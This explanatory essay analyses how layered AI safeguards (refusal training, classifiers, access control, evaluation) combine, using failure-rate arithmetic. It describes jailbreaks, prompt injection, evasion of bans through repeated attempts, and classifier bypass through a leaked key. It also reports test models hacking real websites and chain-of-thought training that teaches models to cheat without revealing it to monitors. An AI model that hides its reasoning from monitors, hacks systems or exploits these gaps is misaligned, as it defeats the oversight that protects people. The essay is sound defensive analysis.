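# When AI safety measures compensate for each other and when the weakest one decides

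## Safety layers and the claim that they back each other up

Companies that build large AI models protect them with several safety measures. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run other software that monitors its inputs and outputs, restrict who may use the most capable versions, and test the model before and after release. The leading developers concede that each of these measures fails some of the time, but they argue that the measures back each other up, so that if one misses a dangerous request, another will probably catch it. Engineers call this defence in depth, and they have relied on it for decades in nuclear power, aviation and computer security.

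The argument that safety layers back each other up is sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong. Whether it holds depends on what each measure does and when it fails, not just on how many measures there are. Five measures that all fail on the same request protect about as well as one, and if each measure guards a different route to harm, the system is only as safe as its least protected route.

### The four kinds of measure

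The first safety layer is training. After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains that this can improve safety because harmless answers become more likely if the human raters consistently reward them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly trained Claude Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. A user who asks it to write ransomware should get a refusal from the model itself.

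Monitoring works from outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside Fable 5 and check each exchange for harmful requests or answers as it happens. When a classifier flags an exchange, it blocks the response, tells the user, and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably innocent, which annoys programmers but lets fewer dangerous requests through. Monitoring can also happen after a conversation ends. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described a cheap model that would scan finished conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. When an AI system also takes actions, such as editing software, those actions can be checked too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes reviews of proposed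 code changes among the safeguards on the company's internal use of its models.

Access control limits who may use a model and for what. The clearest current example is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. An organisation that wants Mythos, for biomedical research or for defending computer networks, has to apply through a verification programme.

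Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out "critical capability levels", points at which a model without further protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One covers models that would give substantial help with high-impact cyber attacks. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to such a level, and sets an alert threshold somewhat below the level to get warning before the model reaches it. Crossing the threshold leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. Evaluation continues after release, when incident reports can lead Google to revise its risk assessment and safeguards.

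Evaluation differs from the other three kinds of safety measure because a test result doesn't block requests. It protects people only if somebody acts on it by holding back a release or adding safeguards. On that condition, all four kinds count as layers. A *layer*, also called a safeguard, is a single safety measure that can stop a harmful event before it causes harm.

### Where the idea of layers comes from

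Defence in depth began as a military term for preparing several successive lines of defence instead of relying on one front. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea. In 1980, US regulators wrote fire rules for older nuclear plants that set out three layers in order. The first was to prevent fires, the second was to detect, control and extinguish those that start, and the third was to ensure that the reactor could still be shut down safely if a fire was not put out promptly. Each later layer is there in case the one before it fails.

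The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines defence in depth as multiple independent and redundant layers of protection. Layers are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. They are redundant if they block the same route to harm, so that all of them must fail before harm occurs. Two emergency pumps at a plant are redundant, but they are not independent if both draw power from the same cable. The Commission's guidance on altering a plant therefore includes checking whether a change weakens the independence of the barriers and whether it creates a new way for a single cause to disable several of them.

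The best-known model of layered defences is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason of the University of Manchester published in 1990. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hazard gets through the stack only when holes in every slice line up. The holes change size and move over time. Some are what Reason called active failures, such as a pilot's navigation error just before a crash. Others are latent and may lie dormant for months. For example, keeping two drugs in similar boxes on the same pharmacy shelf does no harm until someone in a hurry picks up the wrong one.

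Safety specialists now use the Swiss cheese model in hospitals, on oil rigs and in fire services, and critics complain that people apply it too widely and with too little else to support it. A more specific limitation for judging a stack of AI safeguards is that the picture shows that an accident needs the holes to line up, but not how often they do. Illustrators usually scatter the holes at random, and a reader who takes this literally has already assumed that the layers fail independently.

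### How AI developers invoke it

OpenAI has made defence in depth one of its core principles. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* credits the approach to aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and describes stacking defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". The newer *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the principle to the whole life of a model. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to the public.

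Anthropic uses the term in much the same way. It says that each safety mechanism around Fable 5 is imperfect, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. In a later post on the model, it names classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as separate layers. The 2024 plan was more explicit about the order in which the layers act. Its four layers were access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response to newly discovered attacks. Anthropic designed each layer to catch misuse that had passed the earlier ones.

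Google uses the phrase more sparingly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* reserves "defense-in-depth" for the security of its AI systems against theft and tampering. For the dangers of ordinary use, it refers to a "suite of safeguards", which may include safety training, monitoring, user verification and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. But in a separate responsibility report, Google (2026) describes filters outside the model as "additional layers of protection" on top of training. Dung and Mai also note that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, explicitly appealed to defence in depth when discussing misuse in a 2025 paper.

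Unlike the nuclear definition, these statements don't mention independence. OpenAI promises redundancy in its principle, and Anthropic promises in its account of Fable 5 to make attacks difficult, but neither company claims that its layers fail independently. OpenAI comes closest when it writes that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps". That could well be true, but two safeguards can each have gaps that the other lacks and still share the one that an attacker finds.

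### Ten layers, two answers

The *miss rate* of a layer is the share of harmful cases that it fails to stop. For example, in June 2026, a few days after the release of Fable 5, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for all users. Access returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, so its miss rate for that technique is below 1%.

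The miss rate of below 1% applies only to that technique, and the same classifier might do much better or much worse against a different one. The rate also depends on which cases are counted, and that choice is open to dispute. Anthropic maintains that the Amazon prompts produced only routine defensive work that weaker models could do as well, and on that view hardly any of these cases were harmful.

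The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that every layer on a route fails to stop. It is the rate that matters to a possible victim, and it can't be calculated from the layers' separate miss rates alone. OpenAI says that it tests its components both individually and end to end. Individual tests give a miss rate for each layer, but only end-to-end tests measure the joint miss rate directly. If the layers work well, testers need a very large number of attempts to see even one case get through them all.

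Dung and Mai show how much the chance that every safety layer fails depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. Suppose there are ten layers, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, all ten fail together one time in ten, and the last nine layers add nothing. Each layer's miss rate is the same in both situations, so a developer could not tell them apart by testing each layer separately, however carefully.

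Dung and Mai also compare the ten layers with a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Out of ten billion harmful requests, the single technique lets through 100 million. The ten weaker layers let through one request if their failures are independent, and a billion if they always fail together. The stack is therefore either 100 million times better than the single technique or ten times worse, and testing the layers separately cannot show which.

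Real stacks mostly lie between these extremes. Layers that one company builds, with similar data and the same list of threats in mind, will tend to miss some of the same cases, though any two are unlikely to miss exactly the same ones. Designers could in principle do better than independence by aiming each new layer at the known gaps of the others. Because the two extremes differ by a factor of a billion, a developer who wants credit for the second layer, let alone the tenth, has to say roughly where in that range its stack falls, and on what evidence.

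A *weakest-link structure* is worse than either extreme because the failure of any one part is enough for harm. The ten layers so far all guarded the same route to harm, so all ten had to fail. If a weakest-link structure has ten parts and each fails independently one time in ten, at least one fails about two times in three. Adding parts to such a structure makes harm more likely, whereas adding a layer to a redundant stack at worst has no effect.

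Safety layers in the same system can back each other up against one person and fail together against another. Refusals, classifiers and account checks back each other up against a member of the public using a chat window. But someone who steals the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, has the model itself and can run it on private machines without classifiers or account checks. The thief can also try to train the refusals away. Google warns that the release or unauthorised modification of the weights may allow the removal of any safeguard that developers have trained into the model or deployed with it. Safety against a thief therefore depends on whatever protects the weights.

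### Safety cases

Developers increasingly have to justify their safety layers in writing. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long used safety cases. Google now adds one to its risk assessment whenever a model reaches a critical capability level, and describes it as an "assessable argument" that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google then cannot release the model externally until the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk.

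The parts of an argument can support or weaken each other, much as safety layers can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is structured broadly like a safety case. Its first chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training these models received, and direct tests of their alignment. No subclaim on its own supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

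To get from there to "very unlikely", the four have to be at least partly independent evidence. If they all share one blind spot in Anthropic's methods, they are worth little more than the best one alone, like ten layers that fail together. The seventh claim, that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", is different. Threat modelling means listing the ways harm could come about. If Anthropic's staff have missed a serious one, the other seven claims could all be true of the dangers they did consider, and harm could still come from the one they missed.

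## How failure rates combine: multiplying, strongest layer, weakest layer

How well two safety layers protect together depends first on whether harm requires both to fail or only one. Engineers show this difference in fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur to cause harm, as in a redundant stack, while an OR gate joins failures that can each cause harm alone, as in a weakest-link structure.

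Suppose layer A fails on 10% of harmful cases and layer B on 20%. If they fail independently, the overall failure rate is 2% with an AND gate, where both layers must fail, and 28% with an OR gate, where either failure is enough. Independence is a strong assumption, but we can conclude much about the overall rate without it.

### When every layer must fail

In a redundant stack, a harmful case gets through only if A and B both miss it. A misses every case that both layers miss, so the joint miss rate can't be higher than A's 10%. The same reasoning works for any number of layers, so the joint miss rate is at most the smallest single miss rate. Eslamimehr (2026) proves this general rule in one line in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered safeguards around generative AI.

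The strongest layer therefore sets the guaranteed level of protection. Even if B were nearly useless, the stack would still stop 90% of harmful cases, as long as nobody relaxes A because B is there. For Dung and Mai's ten layers, the guaranteed failure rate is no better than one in ten.

At the other end, the joint miss rate can be zero if A and B miss entirely different cases. Two layers are forced to overlap only when their miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one layer misses 70% of cases and another misses 60%, they must both miss at least 30%, because there aren't enough cases for them to fail separately. In symbols, for two miss rates p₁ and p₂:

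max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. Nobody can tighten them using the miss rates alone, because for each limit there is some pattern of failures that reaches it.

If A and B fail independently, the cases A misses are no harder or easier for B than any others. B, which misses 20% of all harmful cases, then also misses 20% of the 10% that get past A, so the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A developer who has only tested A and B separately knows that the joint miss rate lies between 0 and 0.10, but needs further evidence to put it at 0.02.

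The guaranteed limit on the share of attacks that get through can be much higher than the product of the miss rates, even with only a few layers. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with invented rates. The attack is a direct prompt injection, in which a user writes text meant to override the system's instructions. The model refuses 60% of these attacks, a classifier on the input catches 70%, and a filter on the output catches 50%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, so 6% of attacks get through. If the layers may not be independent, the only guarantee is that no more than 30% do.

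The rates also have to be for the same kind of attack. Darapaneni and colleagues repeat the calculation for indirect injections, where the hostile instruction is in a retrieved document. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, not the document, so adding it lowers the share of successful attacks only from 80% to 76%. The model and both filters together stop none of the attempts to retrieve documents the user isn't allowed to read. A developer who averaged each layer's miss rate over all these attacks and then multiplied the averages would get a reassuringly low figure that didn't apply to any one kind of attack.

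### When one failure is enough

In a weakest-link structure, every failure of A and every failure of B counts. The total is at least 20%, because B alone fails that often. It is at most 30%, which happens if the two never fail on the same case. The exact figure is the sum of the two failure rates minus the overlap, since adding the rates counts each shared failure twice:

total failure rate = p₁ + p₂ − joint failure rate

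If the failures are independent, this comes to 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. With more than two parts, the total failure rate is at least the largest single rate and at most the sum of all the rates, capped at 100%.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions. Its example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms. One layer checks that the plan follows the instructions and the home's rules. A second checks that the robot is certified for the conditions in the building, and a third controls its movements to prevent collisions. These layers don't back each other up, so perfect collision avoidance doesn't help if the plan sends the robot into a bathroom with its cameras on.

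The paper gives the three layers illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. Their failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, so the robot operates safely at least 77% of the time, however the failures depend on each other. It can't do better than 90%, the success rate of the worst layer. Bensalem and colleagues then suppose that failing sensors cut the second layer's success rate to 75%, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to 62%. Raising both of the other layers to 99% increases that minimum only to 73%, and even if those two layers never failed, the robot would operate safely only 75% of the time.

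The saying that the weakest part decides therefore applies to a weakest-link structure but not to a redundant one, which is at least as reliable as its strongest layer. Even in a weakest-link structure, the weakest part only sets an upper limit on reliability. The other parts can make the whole much less reliable, especially if there are many of them.

Shared failures raise the failure rate of a redundant stack, because a case gets through when every layer fails on it. They lower the rate in a weakest-link structure, where two failures on the same case count as one. If A fails only on cases where B also fails, the total failure rate is 20% instead of 28%. Bensalem and colleagues therefore say their estimates may be too pessimistic, since several layers share one language model. That is reasonable for the care-home robot. For two classifiers guarding the same route, a shared model would make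 an estimate that assumes independence too optimistic, so whether the argument applies elsewhere depends on the structure.

### What a correlation between misses costs

Between independence and complete overlap, developers need a way to measure how far two layers' misses coincide. The usual one is the correlation φ. To calculate it, score each harmful case 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that stops it. The covariance of the two layers' scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, in other words the excess over what independence would give. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of each layer's scores, which is √(p(1−p)), gives φ. Rearranged, the definition becomes an exact formula for two layers:

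joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

For A and B, the square root is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12, so the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12φ. When φ is 0, the joint miss rate is 0.02, the rate for independent layers. When φ is 0.5, it is 0.08, four times as high, and B misses 80% of the cases that get past A. The joint miss rate can't exceed A's own miss rate of 0.10, so φ can't exceed 0.08/0.12, or about 0.67, at which point B stops nothing that A misses.

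The correlation stops at 0.67 because the probabilities of two events limit how strongly they can be correlated. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) takes the formula from a 1995 article on credit defaults and shows what happens if someone ignores such limits. For two events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, a correlation of −1 would give a joint probability of −0.123, which is impossible. The paper uses the Fréchet bounds to find the possible correlations, which for these events range from about −0.33 to 0.76.

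φ reaches 1 only if both layers miss exactly the same cases, which requires equal miss rates. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that this makes φ a poor measure of dependence. One of their examples is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, against 19 of 158 unvaccinated ones. The link between vaccination and survival looks strong, yet φ is only 0.23. They prefer measures such as Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value it could take given the two rates. For the smallpox data it is 0.83.

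Safety layers have the same problem, and it is worst when one layer is much stronger than the other. If one layer misses 1% of harmful cases and another misses 20%, the highest possible φ is about 0.2. At that value, the weaker layer stops none of the cases that the stronger one misses, even though such a low φ might suggest that the two layers are nearly unrelated. For A and B at φ = 0.5, Cole's coefficient is 0.75, which is three quarters of the way from independence to complete overlap.

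A small φ can also greatly increase the joint miss rate when both layers are good. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful cases. If they are independent, one harmful case in 10,000 gets through both. If φ is 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099, or about 0.0011, which is about 11 times the rate for independent layers. The second layer still misses 1% of harmful cases overall, but it misses about 11% of those that the first one missed. As layers improve, the product p₁p₂ shrinks much faster than the correlation term, so the correlation term comes to make up most of the joint miss rate. Some correlation is likely even between layers built by different teams, because some cases are harder than others for any layer.

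The formula covers only pairs. Suppose three layers each miss half of all cases, and every pair is uncorrelated. If all three were fully independent, they would jointly miss one case in eight, but with only the pairwise figures known, the joint rate could be anything from none to one in four. Finding the actual rate requires counting the cases that all three miss.

### Why a common cause limits the value of more layers

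Some dependence comes from an event that disables several layers at once. For example, a server outage could disable two classifiers that run on the same server. Eslamimehr also lists shared training data, shared base models and shared definitions of what counts as harmful.

Let γ be the share of harmful cases that arrive while such a common cause is present. In the worst case every layer misses all of them, so they add at most γ to the joint miss rate. For the remaining cases, a share of 1 − γ, assume that the layers fail independently with miss rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Writing ∏ε for the product of these rates, the joint miss rate is at most:

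γ + (1 − γ)∏ε

The table applies the bound to layers that each miss 10% of cases when the common cause is absent, with γ at 1%.

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent, with no common cause | Upper bound with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1090 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0110 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The second layer is well worth having. The fourth would cut the joint miss rate by a factor of ten if there were no common cause, but the common cause means it lowers the bound only from 0.0110 to 0.0101. Adding more layers cannot bring the bound below 0.01. If the developer instead keeps three layers and halves the probability of the common cause, for instance by moving one classifier to separate servers, the bound drops to about 0.0060.

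Eslamimehr concludes that if the target is a joint miss rate of 0.001 and the common cause contributes γ = 0.01 to the bound, a developer can't prove that the system meets the target by improving individual layers. The developer has to reduce γ first. The true rate may be lower than the bound, because some layers may keep working through the common cause. It could also be higher if the layers aren't really independent the rest of the time. Estimating γ is hard too, since an event that affects one case in a hundred may not turn up in a short test.

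### False alarms add up

Layers make a second kind of mistake when they block innocent requests. In most redundant stacks any single layer can block a request, which means that a harmless one gets through only if every layer lets it through. False alarms then combine as in a weakest-link structure, even though misses combine as in a redundant one. The share of innocent requests blocked is at least the highest false-alarm rate of any layer and at most the sum of them all. If the layers raise false alarms independently, with rates a₁, a₂ and so on, the share is:

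1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

Two filters with false-alarm rates of 2% and 3% would together block 4.9% of innocent requests. Darapaneni and colleagues get the same figure for the input and output filters in their example, and they expect a higher one for classifiers that work in several languages.

The fourth layer in the table can block many more innocent requests while stopping very few more harmful ones. Suppose each layer independently blocks 2% of innocent requests. Three layers then block 5.9% of them, and four block 7.8%. If 100 requests in every million are harmful, the fourth layer lowers the bound on harmful requests getting through by about 0.09 per million, but blocks nearly 19,000 more innocent ones. A developer might still accept that trade if the harm were terrible enough, but would probably do better to work on the common cause.

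Blocking a request only when two filters both flag it reduces false alarms, because an innocent request gets blocked only if both filters make a mistake. But a harmful request gets through if either filter misses it. The next table compares this rule with blocking a request when either filter flags it, for two independent filters that miss 10% and 20% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% and 3% of innocent ones.

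| Rule | Harmful requests that get through | Innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 2% | 4.9% |
| Both filters must agree | 28% | 0.06% |

Both rows have the same filters. What the system does with their outputs alone determines whether the filters compensate for each other or the weaker one decides the outcome. A list of a company's safeguards may not include this information.

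Anthropic's 2024 plan to have a cheap model screen finished conversations for a stronger one is of the second kind. If the stronger model examines only the conversations the cheap one flags, a harmful conversation goes undetected when either model misses it. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the pair can't catch more harmful conversations than the cheap model does alone, however good the stronger one is.

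### Repeated attempts

A miss rate describes a single attempt, and an attacker can usually make more than one. If each attempt gets through with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the layers have a joint miss rate of one in a thousand, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and about a 63% chance in a thousand. As in a weakest-link system, where one failed part is enough to make the whole system fail, the attacker needs only one successful attempt.

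The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same odds of success. Those odds might instead vary by prompt, with one prompt in a thousand always getting through and the rest never doing so. Sending one randomly chosen prompt a thousand times then gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, while sending a thousand different prompts, each picked at random, gives the 63% chance. However the attempts depend on each other, the chance of at least one success lies between q and k times q, or 100% if that is lower. A company can also interrupt the series by closing an account after the first few blocked requests. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises q, so neither the formula nor the upper limit based on the original q applies.

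Testers therefore need to report how many attempts their results cover. Eslamimehr sent 84 prompts to each of ten models, once each, with the randomness setting at zero. Automated judges scored the answers for harmful compliance from 0 to 1. The eight models with enough judged answers to compare had average scores between 0 and 0.033. Eslamimehr warns that these low scores are not an upper limit on the help an attacker could get. A proposed follow-up would generate ten independent answers to each prompt and report the worst one separately from the single-answer average. The worst answer matters more when one success is enough to cause the harm.

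### Layers within routes

Real systems combine both structures. They usually have several routes to harm, any one of which is enough, and each route may have several layers that all have to fail. The calculation has to combine the layers on each route first, and then combine the routes.

Suppose a company has four layers of protection, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. Three guard the public chat service and one guards the model's weights against theft. If the three chat layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. The weights have a 10% chance of being stolen, so the total risk is between 10% and 10.1%. A fourth layer on the chat service would make almost no difference. If the company instead replaced one of the three chat layers with a second, independent protection for the weights, the chat service and the weights would each have a 1% chance of failure,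 and the total risk would be at most 2%.

That improvement depends on the two protections for the weights failing independently. If one stolen administrator password defeats both, the company has given up a chat layer without making the weights any safer.

Assumptions about how failures depend on each other can determine whether a system can be shown to meet its target. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues calculate the failure probability of a pressure tank, a standard engineering example, from a fault tree with six components whose individual failure rates are known only within a range. If the component failures are independent, the tank fails with a probability of at most 4.1 in 100,000. If nothing is known about their dependence, the upper limit rises to 19 in 100,000. With a required limit of 10 in 100,000, the tank passes if independence is assumed, but it can't be shown to pass if the dependence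 is unknown.

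## What training, monitoring, access control and evaluation can cover for each other

An engineer can draw a fault tree for a pressure tank because the ways a tank can burst are well known, but for an AI system someone first has to list the possible routes to harm. A member of the public might trick the model into helping with an attack, a thief might copy the weights, or the model might do damage while working for the company's own staff. Training, monitoring and access control cover these routes very unevenly.

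A company might again have three layers on its public chat service and one on its weights, but with different miss rates. On the chat service, training misses 10% of harmful attempts, monitoring misses 5% and access checks miss 20%. The security team guarding the weights fails to stop 2% of attempted thefts. If the three chat layers fail independently, an attempt there succeeds one time in a thousand. With one attempt on each route, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.1%, and nearly all of that comes from theft.

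Adding another independent monitor on the chat service that misses 10% of attempts would cut the risk from that route to a tenth, but the total risk would fall only from about 0.021 to 0.020. Halving the security team's failure rate instead would reduce the total risk to about 0.011.

The chat service can still be the route to fix first, because far more people can type into a chat window than can break into a data centre. If a hundred people each try the chat service once and one thief tries for the weights, the total risk is about 11%, and the extra monitor cuts it to 3%. If the three chat layers tend to fail together, as many as one chat attempt in twenty could get through, which would make the chat service less well protected than the weights. The company also has to consider that it can cut off a chat user it catches, but a thief keeps the model for good.

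Most developers have more than two routes to think about. The table shows roughly what guards each of them.

| Route to harm | Training | Monitoring | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat service | Learned refusals | Strict classifiers, later review | Account checks and bans |
| Vetted customers | The same refusals | Looser classifiers, later review | Vetting of each customer |
| Staff, contractors and outside testers | Refusals, unless a test needs them off | Varies with the platform and its settings | Hiring checks, contracts, passwords |
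| Theft of the weights | Refusals that the thief can train away | None after the theft | Security, until it fails |
| The model pursuing its own aims | The very thing in doubt | Review of its actions and reasoning | Sandboxes and limited permissions |

Evaluation has no column because a test rarely stops anything on any route.

### What can stand in for what

Training is the only measure that stays with the model wherever it runs. If a monitor fails, the model still refuses most dangerous requests, and its refusals normally reduce the monitors' workload greatly. But a clever prompt, known as a jailbreak, can get past these refusals, and anyone who has the weights can remove them, so learned refusals are a poor substitute for security.

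Training that keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model might do better than training the model to refuse, because a thief who removed the refusals from a stolen model would not gain knowledge it never had. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shaping a capability in this way from gating it, which leaves the knowledge in the model. Clymer and colleagues are cautious about how well shaping works. Much dangerous knowledge also has innocent uses, which makes it hard to filter out of the training data, and researchers have found ways around current methods of erasing it afterwards.

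Monitoring compensates best for failures of training. If a user talks the model into answering, a classifier can still block the answer. A review the next morning can't replace the missing refusal if that one answer was all the user needed, but it is more useful against somebody whose plan takes months. No monitor helps if the traffic doesn't pass through it, as when someone steals the weights and runs the model on their own hardware.

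Access control is more valuable than its miss rate suggests because it screens people, while training and monitoring act on individual requests. Suppose the account check on the chat service lets in one malicious person in five, and each request then has a 0.5% chance of getting past training and monitoring. Someone who gets in and sends a thousand different requests is almost certain to succeed at least once. But four out of five malicious people never get in, so the overall chance of success can't exceed 20%, however many requests they plan to send. If the account check instead judged each request afresh, with the same miss rate, a malicious person sending a thousand requests would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

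The cap disappears if rejected people can apply again under another name. A failure of access control can also let people bypass other layers, such as monitoring. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the monitoring classifiers that block biological requests.

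Developers deliberately substitute access control for monitoring, as Anthropic does when it vets organisations before giving them Mythos instead of Fable. In the example, the public route has a joint miss rate of 0.001. If vetted customers faced no classifiers, training would still miss 10% of their harmful requests. To make their route as safe as the public one, vetting could let through at most 1% of malicious applicants, a twentieth of the share that passes the ordinary account check. This seems achievable for a hospital with a known laboratory, and harder for a small security firm that opened last month.

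### Evaluation decides how much the other layers do

A developer uses evaluation to decide which safeguards a model needs and how far to trust them. If tests show that a model can't do anything dangerous, evaluation can replace all the other measures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case, in which heightened protections are unnecessary because the model lacks the capability for serious misuse. Once a model has that capability, the developer has to base the safety case on the safeguards instead.

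A mistaken evaluation can weaken several safeguards at once. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the third level of its safety standards, ASL-3, which has one set of requirements for deployment and another for security. The company also had to determine that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4. If it had wrongly ruled out ASL-4, both the public service and the model weights could have had less protection than Anthropic's policy required, even though different measures guard the two.

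Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company in the example wrongly clears a dangerous model. The company protects a cleared model only with learned refusals on the chat service, which miss 10% of misuse attempts, and ordinary security, which fails to stop 20% of theft attempts. With one attempt of each kind, a wrongly cleared model has a 28% chance of causing harm. The possibility of wrong clearance raises the company's overall risk from 2.1% to 3.4%. An extra monitor doesn't reduce this added risk, because the company doesn't switch it on for cleared models.

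Changing the threshold affects every safeguard that depends on it, just as misjudging the model does. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant help but judges that they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but any safeguard that depends on the threshold now starts later.

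Evaluation can open a route to harm, since testers often need a model without its usual protections to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some outside organisations test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), recounts that in one set of evaluations the models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites.

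The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Office of Rep. Casar published. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring of internal use and asked every organisation that tests models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

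### How one measure changes another

What a company does with one layer can raise or lower the miss rates of the others, which we have so far treated as fixed.

Monitoring helps most when it leads to bans. The malicious user described earlier, who has passed the account check, has a 0.5% chance of success with each request. If the company closes the account after five blocked requests, the user's chance of success falls from near certainty to about 2.5%. But someone who can open 40 accounts gets 200 requests and a 63% chance. The ban therefore does little unless an identity check makes new accounts hard to get, and the identity check does little against repeated attempts unless something triggers the ban. The company also has to count failed attempts, including those the model refuses, because an unlogged refusal brings the attacker no closer to a ban.

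Monitoring can also improve the other layers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used what it learned from them to strengthen its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data of both the model and the classifiers every day, so a jailbreak caught by any one layer strengthens all of them. A jailbreak that every layer misses never enters the training data unless an outsider reports it.

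Training can make monitoring worse. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If a developer also grades this reasoning during training and penalizes the model for writing about cheating, the model can improve its grade either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The monitor raises fewer alarms in both cases, so the developer may mistake a less effective monitor for a better-behaved model.

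Anthropic has accidentally let models' reasoning leak into the grading during training several times. Its August 2026 report, which thezvi quotes, estimates that this happened in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic believes the leak substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning. The company had previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more.

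Training can also make an evaluation less informative. If a developer trains its safeguards on the attacks its testers use, the safeguards will do well in the next test without necessarily doing better against other attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore allow training on the testers' attacks only through the daily patching that would also happen after release.

Finally, people may take less care over a layer because they know that others exist. Suppose the teams responsible for training, monitoring and account checks each let their miss rate double because two other layers remain. The joint miss rate rises eightfold, from 0.001 to 0.008, although no team has done anything that looks reckless. Outsiders can't easily show that this has happened at a particular company, but a developer can guard against it by setting each team a target that stays the same when another layer is added.

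### A safety case built on time

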